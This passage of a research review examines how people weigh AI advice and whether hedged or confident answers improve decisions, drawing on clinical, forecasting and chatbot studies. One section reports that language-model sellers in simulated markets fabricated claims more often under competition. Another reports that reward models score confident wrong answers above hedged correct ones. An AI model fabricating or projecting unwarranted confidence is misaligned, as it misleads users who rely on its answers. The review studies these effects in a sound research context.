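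The radiologists made a second error. They treated the AI's prediction as if it were independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose that 10% of patients have a condition, and that a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance at 30%. The AI also gives 30%, based on the same shadow. Its prediction adds no new information, so the radiologist should stay at 30%. A radiologist who treated the two readings as fully independent would go up to 62%. One who made the same mistake but gave the AI about a quarter of the proper weight would go up to 38%, which is closer to the right answer but still too high.

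Underweighting alone could not have made the radiologists worse. If a person moves in the right direction but not far enough, any decision that changes will change for the better. The harm came from the second error, ignoring the overlap, which can move people too far or in the wrong direction. According to the model, in 25% of readings radiologists who ignored the overlap would still move in the right direction without going too far. In these readings, the AI reduced their average error by 0.111 on a scale from 0 to 1. In 54% of readings they would move in the right direction but might overshoot, and the error rose by 0.033. In the remaining 22% they would move in the wrong direction, and the error rose by 0.043. Weighted by how common they were, these changes add up to almost zero.

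These results only partly support the view that people ignore uncertain advice. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight overall. But when the AI put the chance of a condition between 20% and 60%, they raised their own estimates on average, where an ideal reasoner would have lowered them. They would have done better to rely on their own judgement than to use these uncertain predictions as they did.

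### Dermatologists who rarely changed their minds

Other specialists hardly changed their answers. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, showed 223 dermatologists 24 images of skin lesions online. The dermatologists rated each lesion on a scale from definitely benign to definitely malignant, saw an AI's rating and could then revise their own. The researchers told them that the AI was 80% accurate, and they had it give wrong ratings for five of the 24 images.

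After seeing the AI's advice, dermatologists corrected a wrong first answer in only 139 of the 1,384 cases (10%) where the AI was right. They kept a right first answer in 487 of the 569 cases (86%) where the AI was wrong. Their accuracy rose by about one percentage point on average, although the AI was right far more often than they were alone. More experienced dermatologists relied on the AI less.

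The dermatologists kept 86% of their right answers out of a general reluctance to change their answers rather than good judgement. In the signal-detection formula, their hit rate was 10% and their false alarm rate 14%, so when they disagreed with the AI, they were no better at accepting its right advice than its wrong advice. The scoring may have contributed, because Küper and colleagues counted answers near the middle of the scale as wrong. A small move could therefore make a right answer wrong, while a confident wrong answer needed a large move to become right.

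### Does it help to show the AI's confidence?

If people gave all advice too little weight, showing them when the AI is confident might persuade them to take more of it. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) tested this in an early experiment with 72 online workers. Participants used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Training and extra statistics made them about as accurate as the AI, so they had no reason to defer to it every time. Half of them saw the AI's confidence, expressed as how many times out of ten it was right about similar people.

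As intended, people relied on the AI more when its confidence score was high, even in a version where they had to hand over the decision without seeing its prediction. But the scores did not make the final decisions more accurate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people also need knowledge that helps them correct the AI's mistakes. They had told half of the participants a fact that the AI did not use, the person's marital status, but this fact added little, since an AI was right 84% of the time with it and 83% without it. With only nine people in each combination of conditions, the study could also easily have missed a modest gain in accuracy.

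A much larger body of evidence supports the same conclusion. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in standard deviations (Hedges' g). People with an AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.23). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

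People working with an AI did better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People identified birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. They spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept every answer it gave. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

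Displaying the AI's confidence or explaining its advice made no significant difference to these results. The lack of effect from explanations is a problem for Yaniv's account of discounting, since an explanation gives people some of the reasons behind the advice that they otherwise lack. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers should pay less attention to both features. But their analysis compares experiments that also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems, and the results varied greatly. Confidence displays could have helped in some experiments and done harm in others, depending on their quality, with no clear effect on average.

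### Self-confidence and generative AI

People who use a chatbot can fall back on their own judgement by not asking it for advice. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked 200 people in the United States to plan four events, such as a camping trip and a staff retreat. Before planning each one, participants rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI. They could then click to see a plan written by GPT-4 and use as much of it as they liked.

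Participants who were more confident in their own planning asked for the AI's plan less often, and when they did ask, their final plans were less similar to it. Those who were more confident in the AI asked more often and kept closer to the AI's text. This fits the idea that people weigh an adviser's judgement against their own, so a hedge could matter most to those who already think they can manage alone.

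But the participants as a group asked for the advice on 81% of events, and more than half of the plans they then submitted were over 80% similar to the AI's text by the researchers' measure. The researchers had removed an important step from each AI plan. Only 15% of the plans by people who saw the AI's version included that step, compared with 30% of those by people who declined it. Because people chose whether to see the AI's plan, those who declined may have been better planners to begin with. Even so, the amount of copying suggests that egocentric discounting is weaker when people have not formed their own opinion and the AI offers to save them work. Yaniv's students and the dermatologists, by contrast, had already committed to an answer.

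### Keeping the judgements apart

If people use AI advice badly, one solution is not to show it to them. Berger and colleagues propose a procedure they call a hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer either, breaks the tie.

Suppose the AI is right 77% of the time, each person is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The first person and the AI are both right in 53.9% of cases and disagree in 39.2%. The second person settles 70% of the disagreements correctly, which brings the share of correct answers to 81.3%. In the earlier example with the same accuracies, a person who received the AI's advice was right 74.6% of the time.

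Berger and colleagues tested the procedure on their ten datasets by pairing people who had judged the same cases without advice. The datasets contain more than 41,000 decisions. The tree was more accurate than AI advice in every dataset, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall. The table shows how often each method was right when the AI disagreed with the first person.

| | Person who sees the AI's advice | Independent second person |
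|---|---|---|
| AI is right | 34% | 71% |
| AI is wrong | 80% | 47% |

The second person often repeated the AI's mistakes. But correct advice contradicted the first person in 21% of all cases and wrong advice did so in 13%, so the tree gained more from the correct advice than it lost from the wrong advice.

The procedure needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. It also needs people who are reasonably good at the task. When the AI gave explanations, the procedure did worse than advice in three of 16 comparisons, all on fake hotel reviews, where people working alone were right only 51% of the time. The comparison also slightly favours the procedure, because it uses two people's judgement on the hardest cases while the advised person works alone. Some of the gain may come from the extra person rather than from keeping the judgements independent.

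Dividing cases between the AI and radiologists avoids the need for a second person. Agarwal and colleagues used their data to work out who should decide each case, given the AI's probability and the costs of a radiologist's time and a missed diagnosis. Under the best policy, either the AI or a radiologist decided most cases alone, and radiologists saw the AI's prediction in few cases. The policy with the fewest costly errors also saved about $5 of radiologists' time per patient, compared with having them read every case unaided.

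Under this policy, the AI's uncertainty determines who decides the case, but the radiologist never sees that uncertainty. The AI should abstain when it is unsure, because radiologists working alone then do better than both the AI and radiologists who see its prediction. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the policy from past readings and did not try it in a clinic, where radiologists who knew they were getting only the difficult cases might work differently. Direct tests of such arrangements are rare. Only three of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance, and the average gain over the better of people alone or AI alone was not statistically significant.

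### How much of this is due to hedging?

Most of these studies show that people use advice badly, but not that hedges make them use it worse. Testing that requires giving people the same advice with and without a hedge, as Kim and colleagues did with medical answers. Of the studies here, Zhang and colleagues came closest, since they randomly assigned people to see the AI's confidence or not.

The other experiments had different aims. Yaniv's advisers gave only a year. Agarwal and colleagues always showed the AI's predictions as probabilities, so we don't know how radiologists would have responded to a plain yes or no on the same cases. The radiologists might have done even worse with a decisive wrong answer than with an uncertain one. Colombatto and colleagues gave everyone the same general warning that AI systems can make mistakes. The dermatologists saw the AI's confidence vary a little,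 but Küper and colleagues set it at random within a narrow range, so it didn't indicate which answers were wrong.

People may also take more from advice than these measures suggest. *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* reports experiments in which advice significantly increased people's confidence, and concludes that people take more advice than researchers had generally suspected. When an adviser agrees with them, people may keep their estimate and become surer of it. The weight on advice does not measure this added confidence. A hedge could usefully keep people from becoming too sure of an answer they share with the AI, and the weight on advice would not measure that effect either.

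Finally, a hedge can do little harm to people who already ignore most advice. If the dermatologists had ignored the AI entirely, they would have made only about one fewer correct decision in every 100. They missed far more correct decisions by keeping a wrong answer when the AI had the right one, which happened in 1,245 of their 5,352 decisions (23%). If hedges had appeared only on doubtful cases, their absence elsewhere might have persuaded the dermatologists to accept more of the right advice.

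## The case that people go to whoever sounds surest

In most of the experiments described so far, people could only take the advice or keep their own answer. Outside the laboratory, someone who reads "I'm not sure" from one chatbot can ask another, search the web or phone a friend. If people go to whichever source sounds most certain, a model that hedges honestly will lose them to a source that sounds surer, even when that source is wrong more often.

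We would expect people to go to whoever sounds surest because of the confidence heuristic, the rule of thumb that an adviser who sounds surer knows more.

### Why the rule often works

In a 2009 New Scientist report, reposted in Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*, overconfidence researcher Don Moore points out that people tend to be surer about subjects they know well, giving a narrower range of answers, so it often makes sense to follow the most confident person.

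Suppose half the advisers in a field are experts who are right 90% of the time, and half are novices who are right 60% of the time. A client who picks an adviser at random gets correct advice 75% of the time. If every adviser states their confidence honestly, the client can choose one who claims to be 90% sure and get correct advice 90% of the time, without knowing anything about the subject.

The rule gets weaker if some novices bluff. If a share q of them also claim to be 90% sure, then

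accuracy of advisers who claim to be 90% sure = (0.9 + 0.6q) ÷ (1 + q)

When half the novices bluff, a client who follows the surest adviser gets right advice 80% of the time. When they all bluff, the figure is 75%, the same as picking at random. Following the surest adviser becomes harmful only if the people who know less sound surer than those who know more. If the experts honestly say "90%" and the novices claim to be certain, the client always picks a novice and gets right advice only 60% of the time.

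Chatbots may not resemble honest advisers, since Steyvers and colleagues found that chatbots' ordinary explanations conveyed little of their internal confidence. Two chatbots may also differ in tone because of how developers trained them. A strong model trained to admit doubt could sound less sure than a weaker model without this training, and the confidence heuristic would then lead people to the weaker one.

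### Advisers who gain by sounding sure

The psychologists Paul Price and Eric Stone reported three experiments on the heuristic in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (2004). College students compared two fictional financial advisers who had judged how likely various stocks were to rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the overconfident one. According to a Wake Forest University press release, *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), the advisers judged 24 stocks and two thirds of the students would rather have hired the overconfident adviser.

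The two advisers were right about the same number of stocks, but the students thought the overconfident adviser knew more. In the third experiment, the advisers' confidence also affected how many stocks the students believed each had judged correctly. If confidence can change people's impression of a track record, seeing an adviser's results may not be enough to correct a mistaken first impression.

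An overconfident adviser can do harm even if they are right as often as a calibrated one. Suppose two advisers each expect the same 24 stocks to rise, and 18 do. One adviser gives each stock a 75% chance of rising and the other gives each a 95% chance. A client who only wants to know which way a stock will probably go can use either adviser. But a client who borrows to buy any stock with at least a 90% chance of rising would borrow for all 24 if they believed the overconfident adviser, and would lose money on six.

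Price and Stone's advisers were fictional and could not respond to what clients wanted. In *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* (2011), Radzevick and Moore studied people who sold advice. The 2009 New Scientist report describes what appears to be one of their experiments. Volunteers earned cash for correctly guessing people's weights from photographs. In each of eight rounds, they bought advice from one of four other volunteers. Before buying, they could see how confident each adviser was but not which weights the adviser had chosen. The behavioural economist Dan Ariely explains that advisers gave percentages for weight ranges. An adviser might put 70% on 170 to 179 pounds and split the rest among other ranges, while a surer one would put nearly everything on one range.

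From the start, the more confident advisers found more buyers, and advisers' answers became more precise as the rounds went on. In later rounds, buyers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong before, but their preference for confidence outweighed this. This increase in precision disappeared when buyers had only one adviser and chose whether to buy.

Radzevick and Moore found that advisers were overconfident even when each was paired with a single customer, and that overconfidence helped them sell their advice. Competition made them more overconfident, including when some advisers were better than others, probably because an adviser with rivals has to seem better than those rivals as well as the customer's own guess. Chatbot users are more like customers with four advisers than customers with one, since they can open a rival product in seconds.

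Other researchers, including Sah, Moore and MacCoun in later work, have found that advisers gain less from overconfidence when clients get clear feedback on accuracy. But honesty may still put an adviser at a disadvantage, even with feedback. *The Confidence Game* (2026) presents a mathematical model of an AI that reports its confidence to a user, who then decides whether to give it a task. The AI may gain by distorting its reports, but it risks losing the user's trust. The user is learning about both the AI's honesty and its ability, and a single result can raise their opinion of one while lowering their opinion of the other. If an AI warns that it may well fail and then does, the user has more reason to believe its warnings but less reason to use it.

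Competition can also make AI systems less truthful. In the simulated markets of *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), language models acting as sellers rarely fabricated anything when they had a distinctive product, but did so much more often when many sellers offered the same one. This is only a loose parallel to Radzevick and Moore's result, since the 2026 paper measured fabrication rather than how sure the sellers sounded.

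### How raters penalise hedges

*GPT has become financially literate* (2023) applied Price and Stone's finding to chatbots early on, warning that people would believe wrong answers if a model delivered them confidently. The preference for confident advice could also affect how models learn to write. Developers commonly ask people to choose the better of two replies. They use these choices to train a reward model, which predicts how much people will like a reply, and then train the chatbot to produce replies that score highly. If the raters dislike hedges, the chatbot can learn to avoid them before any user has left for a more confident source.

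In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for a dislike of hedges in four public datasets that developers had used to train a reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose, a small but statistically significant difference. Since each comparison has one chosen and one rejected text, these figures imply that raters rejected a text with a hedge about 53% of the time. They don't show that the hedges caused the rejections, because the hedged texts may have been worse in other ways.

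The reward model's penalty looks much larger. Zhou and colleagues had it score answers to questions about capital cities, varying how the answers opened. Plain statements averaged 4.03, openings with explicit certainty 0.82 and hedged openings −1.86. They also found that models trained on human preferences expressed certainty more often than doubt, while their earlier versions did the opposite. These results fit the idea that training can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong habit in a chatbot, but Zhou and colleagues did not test this by retraining a model without the penalty.

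In direct comparisons, raters chose plain texts 9% more often than texts with added certainty, and the reward model didn't score the added certainty higher either. Sounding surer doesn't always help, perhaps because a plain answer already sounds sure enough. When Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people only the opening of an AI's answer, the participants were willing to rely on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on openings such as "I'm certain". A chatbot therefore doesn't need to say it is certain to have an advantage over one that hedges.

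Newer reward models have the same problem. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, including the one Zhou and colleagues had examined and others among the best available. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to some answers and left others direct. All five models scored a wrong answer higher when it was direct than when it was hedged. When only the right answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. Training a chatbot with such a reward model would sometimes reward it more for a confident mistake than for a cautious correct answer.

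Fein and colleagues reduced this bias by removing the part of a reward model's internal activity that corresponded to hedging. So the penalty for hedging is partly a fault in the training tools that developers can correct, and it doesn't necessarily reflect a fixed preference among users.

Votes by ordinary users show a similar pattern to the training data. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) measured how strongly different traits were associated with winning on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' replies and vote for the better one. A positive score means that voters tended to favour the trait. More confident statements scored 0.10, almost as high as greater factual correctness (0.11), while admitting limits or uncertainty scored −0.05. These associations are weaker than those for structured formatting (0.17) and length (0.16), and they are only correlations. The voters were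 also judging replies and may not have had a decision to make based on them.

### Would users leave?

Wei Xing made a more direct prediction in 2025, in response to OpenAI's proposal to change how tests score models that admit uncertainty. Xing argued that users would leave a chatbot that said "I don't know" to 30% of questions, but did not measure whether they did. The prediction also concerns abstention, where the AI gives no advice. A hedged answer still gives the user some advice, so even if Xing is right about abstention, users might stay with a chatbot that hedged just as often.

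*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this prediction by showing 599 people in the United States an AI's responses to 18 general questions on topics such as health and law. The AI answered every question for some participants and declined to answer two (11%) or four (22%) for others, with or without a short explanation. Half of the answers it gave were wrong.

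People liked the refusals least, rating unexplained ones at about 1.2 on a five-point scale. They were more satisfied even with wrong answers, though they recognised that these were less accurate than the right ones. An explanation such as "I couldn't find sufficient relevant information" raised satisfaction with refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 when the AI refused twice. When it refused four times, the increase from 1.24 to 1.41 was not statistically significant.

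But at the end, participants also rated the AI as a whole on 13 items, including whether they intended to use it in future. The average rating did not differ significantly between the AI that always answered and those that refused. The exception was people with a strong need for closure, who like definite answers and dislike ambiguity. They rated the AI that always answered 0.41 points higher than those that refused.

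Nahar and colleagues also found that refusals did not make the AI's other answers seem more trustworthy, though they might have if people had taken them as a sign of care. The participants were right not to trust the other answers more, because refusals in the experiment were unrelated to accuracy, and half of the remaining answers were wrong however often the AI refused. An AI that refused mainly when it would have been wrong might earn more trust over time.

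This is limited evidence against a mass departure. The highest refusal rate was 22%, not 30%, and the participants had not chosen the questions or needed the answers. They had no rival chatbot to turn to, and the researchers measured what people intended to do, using one of 13 items. An AI that gives wrong answers half the time is also much worse than the products people would be leaving today.

Interviews with users of a real system show that people react differently when an AI declines to answer. *Learning from AVA* (2026) describes an AI assistant for policy and development research, designed to abstain when it lacked evidence. Some users found "I don't know" useful and took it as a prompt to rephrase the question. Another user warned that if the assistant kept doing this, "I'm just going to go and use Google." These comments don't show how common either reaction is, or whether the unhappy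 user left.

What people would get by switching also matters. Suppose a chatbot abstains on 30 of 100 questions and a rival answers all of them, getting 12 of those 30 right. Someone who moves to the rival gains 12 right answers and 18 wrong ones. If wrong answers do enough harm, that person is worse off, but unless they check the answers, they may notice only that the rival always gives an answer.

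### When people prefer uncertain advice

*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), by Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons, provides the strongest evidence against the idea that people simply choose certainty. In its 11 studies, 4,806 participants received advice about an uncertain event. As in earlier research, people thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure" than of confident ones. But they did not think less of advisers who gave a range of outcomes, stated a probability or said that one event was "more likely" than another. When participants had to choose between two advisers, they more often chose the one whose advice was uncertain.

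Those studies measured what people thought of the advice and which adviser they chose. Gaertig and Simmons later measured whether people followed the advice, in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice...* (2023). Across 12 studies, 17,615 participants first made their own forecasts, mostly of scores in upcoming games, and then saw a forecast from a statistical model or a human adviser. Some saw only a best guess, such as 45 total points, while others saw the same guess with a range, such as a 75% chance that the total would be between 30 and 60. In most of the studies, participants then chose whether to submit their own forecast or the adviser's, and could earn a small bonus for accuracy.

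The table shows how often participants took the adviser's forecast in four of the studies, including the only one in which they took it less often when it came with a range.

| What people forecast | Participants | Best guess only | Best guess with a range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball scores, one choice for all games | 376 | 10.4% | 17.5% |
| Hits in baseball games | 1,076 | 50.6% | 49.6% |
| Football scores | 3,842 | 30.4% | 33.1% |
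| Answers to a survey | 1,959 | 34.8% | about 41% |

The decrease for baseball was not statistically significant. In the other 11 studies, people followed the advice more when it included a range, and the increase was significant in seven. In the studies of sports forecasts, the average increase was about three percentage points. Participants still kept their own forecasts most of the time, although the model's were usually better, so the egocentric discounting described earlier influenced them much more than the range did.

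Gaertig and Simmons suggest two reasons why a range might persuade people. People who know that games are unpredictable may not believe an adviser who seems to know the exact score. A range also lets people check their own forecast. Someone who predicted 70 points and learns that the total will probably be between 30 and 60 has good reason to think their own forecast is wrong.

More persuasive advice does not always lead to better decisions. In one baseball study, all the advice was random and worse than the participants' own forecasts, yet adding a range raised the share who followed it from 31.1% to 35.4%. In another, researchers gave some people good advice and others bad, and the effect of the range did not differ significantly between the two groups, so it made people no better at judging the advice.

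### How both sets of results can hold

The findings conflict less than they first appear to. An adviser who says "I'm not sure" admits a weakness in their own knowledge, which gives the listener a reason to ask someone else, whereas one who forecasts between 30 and 60 points is describing how uncertain the game is. Giving a sensible range takes knowledge, and the adviser can give it with complete assurance. Gaertig and Simmons's participants penalised advisers for lacking assurance, but not for acknowledging that the outcome was uncertain. The hedge that Kim and colleagues added to medical answers, "I'm not sure, but it seems like", is the kind that such participants penalised.

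Price and Stone's result needs a further explanation, because both of their advisers gave probabilities and students preferred the adviser whose probabilities were more extreme. The best estimate from someone who knows nothing about a stock is that it has a 50% chance of rising, so 95% looks like a sign of inside knowledge. In all these experiments, people may have been looking for evidence that the adviser knew something. They could find it in an extreme probability or a well-judged range, but not in "I'm not sure". This explanation fits the results, but the experiments weren't designed to test it.

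People also differ in what they take as a sign of knowledge. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports experiments on financial advice, product performance and sports in which reflective thinkers saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. This preference disappeared when there were cues that the situation was highly certain. Price and Stone had earlier found that students with a greater need for cognition, who enjoy thinking hard, tended to prefer the extreme adviser. The two results seem to conflict, but both could be right, because people who enjoy thinking don't necessarily question their first impressions.

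In the same experiments on reflective thinking, advisers who made several predictions could seem more expert by lowering their average confidence, as long as their confidence varied more from one prediction to the next. This suggests that an AI would seem more expert if it hedged on some answers and stated others plainly than if it attached the same warning to everything. Nahar and colleagues saw no such benefit from occasional refusals, but a refusal gives people no prediction to judge.

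These favourable results may apply less to chatbots, because most of Gaertig and Simmons's evidence comes from forecasts, while many of the questions people put to chatbots have an answer that someone already knows. Nobody knows the score of a game before it starts, so even the best adviser should be uncertain. But if an AI is only 70% confident about the capital of Mauritania, it doesn't know the answer, and the user can reasonably expect to find a source that does.

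### Trust across many studies

Two recent meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, suggest that stating uncertainty usually has little effect on trust. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) pooled 28 studies that compared messages with and without uncertainty. It found no overall effect on trust in the source, and 23 of the studies individually found none. The result was the same in the seven studies without major flaws in their methods.

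*A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) combined 43 articles and separated different kinds of uncertainty. Admitting gaps in knowledge (epistemic uncertainty) slightly raised perceived credibility (d = 0.09, in standard deviations). A randomly chosen person who had read about the uncertainty would give a higher rating than one who hadn't about 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Technical uncertainty and uncertainty about whether experts agree did not affect credibility, but slightly worsened people's attitudes (d = −0.15 and −0.12).

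These averages make it hard to argue that admitting uncertainty generally destroys trust. Particular wordings could still reduce it, since opposite effects from "I'm not sure" and a numerical range could cancel out in an average. Dries and colleagues also point out that most studies used fictitious communicators and that control messages varied, with some expressing certainty and others just omitting the uncertainty.

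A more basic difficulty in applying such results to competition between chatbots is that a source can keep nearly all of its users' trust and still lose them to a rival they trust slightly more. Suppose everyone rates a hedging chatbot at 4.0 out of 5 and a decisive one at 4.1. A study of trust would find a trivial difference, but if people always used the chatbot they rated higher, the hedging one would have no users. Real people disagree and have habits, so the effect would be smaller, but we can't work out how much smaller from ratings of one source at a time.

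### The missing choice experiment

To test whether people go to whoever sounds surest, researchers would need to offer them both a hedging AI and a decisive one and record which they use. No controlled experiment seems to have done this. Gaertig and Simmons had people choose between advisers, but not between two AI systems they could return to. Chatbot Arena voters choose between AI replies, but they judge one pair at a time and don't bear the consequences.

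*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) suggests that such votes may not reliably predict what people will use. Participants compared responses from several AI advisers and later chose one of them, or none, for new tasks. At first they more often picked an adviser that shared their reasoning than one that shared their decisions, but this preference weakened for the new tasks. The study did not vary whether the advisers hedged, but researchers could use the same design to compare hedged with decisive advice.

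Moore's market for weight guesses would also be easy to adapt. In each round, participants could choose between two equally accurate AI advisers, one of which hedged on its doubtful answers. Researchers could record the participants' final decisions to see whether those who left the hedging adviser became less accurate. Chatbot companies could compare how many users return after hedged and decisive answers, but they do not appear to have published such figures.

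## Whether hedges help people tell right advice from wrong

Someone who keeps using an AI that hedges may get better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, which would show up as higher discrimination (d′), or they may just follow fewer of its answers. Researchers who expect hedges to improve decisions are assuming the first change. If people mainly rely on their own judgement instead, we would see only the second. To tell the two apart, we need to know how often each experiment's participants followed right advice and how often they followed wrong advice.

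### Random hedges on medical questions

Much of the later work on hedging by chatbots builds on the experiment by Kim and colleagues. In September 2023 they recruited American workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and kept 404 of the 656 responses after quality checks. Everyone answered the same eight yes-or-no medical questions. The researchers had checked that no popular search engine answered the questions directly.

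One of the four groups, with 104 people, saw the AI's answers with no hedges. In two other groups, the AI hedged on four of its eight answers, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but I'd guess that", 92 people) or impersonally ("It's not clear, but it seems like", 94 people). The fourth group, with 114 people, had no AI.

The AI was right on four questions, and Kim and colleagues chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedged answer was just as likely to be right as an unhedged one. They did this to compare the same answers with and without hedges, and to avoid assuming that a real model would know when to hedge.

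| Group | Agreed with the AI | Final answer right | Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | Willingness to use the AI (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.95 | 3.25 |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 3.66 | 2.91 |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.80 | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | – | – |

Compared with the group with no hedges, the group with first-person hedges differed significantly on all four measures, while the group with impersonal hedges did not differ significantly on any.

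People without the AI were the most accurate, and they also finished faster than those who saw its answers without hedges (1.57 minutes per question against 2.13). About 93% of answers in the group without the AI drew on people's own web searches, compared with 19% in the group that saw unhedged answers. The AI was right on half of the yes-or-no questions, which is no better than chance, so participants who trusted it instead of searching the web relied on a less accurate source.

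### Recovering agreement with right and wrong answers

First-person hedges lowered agreement by about 6 points and raised accuracy by about 9. These two averages are enough to work out roughly how people treated right and wrong answers. Let R be the share of the AI's right answers that people agreed with, and W the share of its wrong answers. Because the AI was right half the time,

agreement = (R + W) ÷ 2

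accuracy = (R + 1 − W) ÷ 2

The second equation holds because anyone who disagrees with a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question must be right. Adding the equations gives R, and subtracting them gives W:

R = agreement + accuracy − 0.5

W = agreement − accuracy + 0.5

For the group with no hedges, R is 0.809 + 0.639 − 0.5, or about 95%, and W is 67%. Kim and colleagues also analysed right and wrong answers separately, so we can check the method against their figures.

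| Group | Agreed with right answers: recovered | Agreed with right answers: published | Agreed with wrong answers: recovered | Agreed with wrong answers: published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 94.8% | 88.5% | 67.0% | 67.0% |
| First-person hedges | 97.6% | 90.2% | 52.0% | 52.2% |
| Impersonal hedges | 95.5% | 88.7% | 59.7% | 59.9% |
| No AI | 82.6% | 77.9% | 34.2% | 35.3% |

The figures for wrong answers match to within about a point, but the recovered figures for right answers are 5 to 7 points too high. This is probably because all the published percentages are estimates from regression models, which allow for differences between participants and between questions. Estimates from separate models don't have to add up as raw shares would. In both sets of figures, first-person hedges cut agreement with wrong answers by about 15 points and did not reduce agreement with right ones.

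The published rates give a d′, a measure of how well people separate right answers from wrong ones, of 0.76 for the group with no hedges and 1.24 for the group with first-person hedges. People without the AI score 1.15, because their own answers matched its right answers more often than its wrong ones. So unhedged answers made people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones than they would have been alone, and first-person hedges brought them back to about the level of people without the AI. This is weaker evidence than the overall rise in accuracy, because Kim and colleagues had not planned the separate analysis.

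### Why random hedges could help

This result is odd, because a random hedge contains no information about whether the answer is right. The AI may have been so poor that people gained by ignoring it, but that would not fully explain the result. If it did, hedges would have moved people towards what they would have done without the AI, whether its answer was right or wrong. Moving them 47% of the way towards the group without AI would explain why agreement with wrong answers fell from 67% to 52%. But it would also have reduced agreement with right answers from 88.5% to about 84%, and the actual figure was 90%.

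A better explanation is that hedges led people to check the answers. In the group with first-person hedges, participants reported using their own web search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones, a significant difference. They reported relying on the AI's answer itself for 57% of hedged answers and 73% of unhedged ones. Among the 186 people who saw either kind of hedge, 13 wrote that the AI's uncertainty had made them search for themselves, and 11 that it had made them use the links in its answer. People who check will usually keep a right answer and may drop a wrong one, because the search gives them information that the hedge doesn't.

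But the extra searching on hedged answers cannot be the whole explanation. Participants who saw first-person hedges were right on 75.7% of the questions with a hedge and 73.6% of those without, which was not a significant difference. Both figures are well above the 63.9% in the group that never saw a hedge. When the AI gave a wrong answer with no hedge, people who had seen first-person hedges elsewhere were right 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% in the group with no hedges. About half of the benefit on wrong answers therefore extended to those without a hedge. Perhaps seeing an AI sometimes say "I'm not sure" reminds people that it can be wrong and makes them more careful with all its answers. Impersonal hedges had no such effect on unhedged wrong answers (32.8%), so the effect may depend on the wording of the hedge or be due to chance.

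Other uninformative cues have not helped people in the same way. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 participants judged the prices of used cars with help from an AI that combined an assessment based on photographs with one based on specifications. Some participants could see whether the two assessments agreed. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time, whether or not the assessments agreed. Visible agreement made people follow the AI more, including when it was wrong. Visible disagreement, which is effectively a hedge, did not change their decisions. Participants who saw the cue got no better at telling right advice from wrong.

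### Hedges placed only on mistakes

In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) tested what happens if an AI hedges only when it is wrong. They used a puzzle whose two players see different things. The person sees a target pattern of four pieces. The AI can't see the pattern, but it has 24 pieces, many of them alike, and must place the ones the person describes. If the person asks for "the pink piece" and there are several, the AI may pick the wrong one. In the games used for this study, the person could not see the board.

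The 210 participants read recorded exchanges between earlier players and GPT-4.1, each ending with a message in which the AI reported a move. Responding as if they were the human player, they could accept the move, undo it, ask the AI to explain it, or give a clearer instruction. The AI had picked the right piece in only about 36% of these moves.

Each participant saw one of five versions. In the table, d′ and c are calculated from the average rates, and a negative c means that people leaned towards accepting moves.

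| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.02 | −0.79 |
| The message plus a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 0.61 | −0.49 |
| The description plus hedges on wrong moves only | 73.7% | 36.4% | 0.98 | −0.14 |
| The description plus hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% | 0.25 | −0.13 |
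| The original message plus a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 0.90 | 0.07 |

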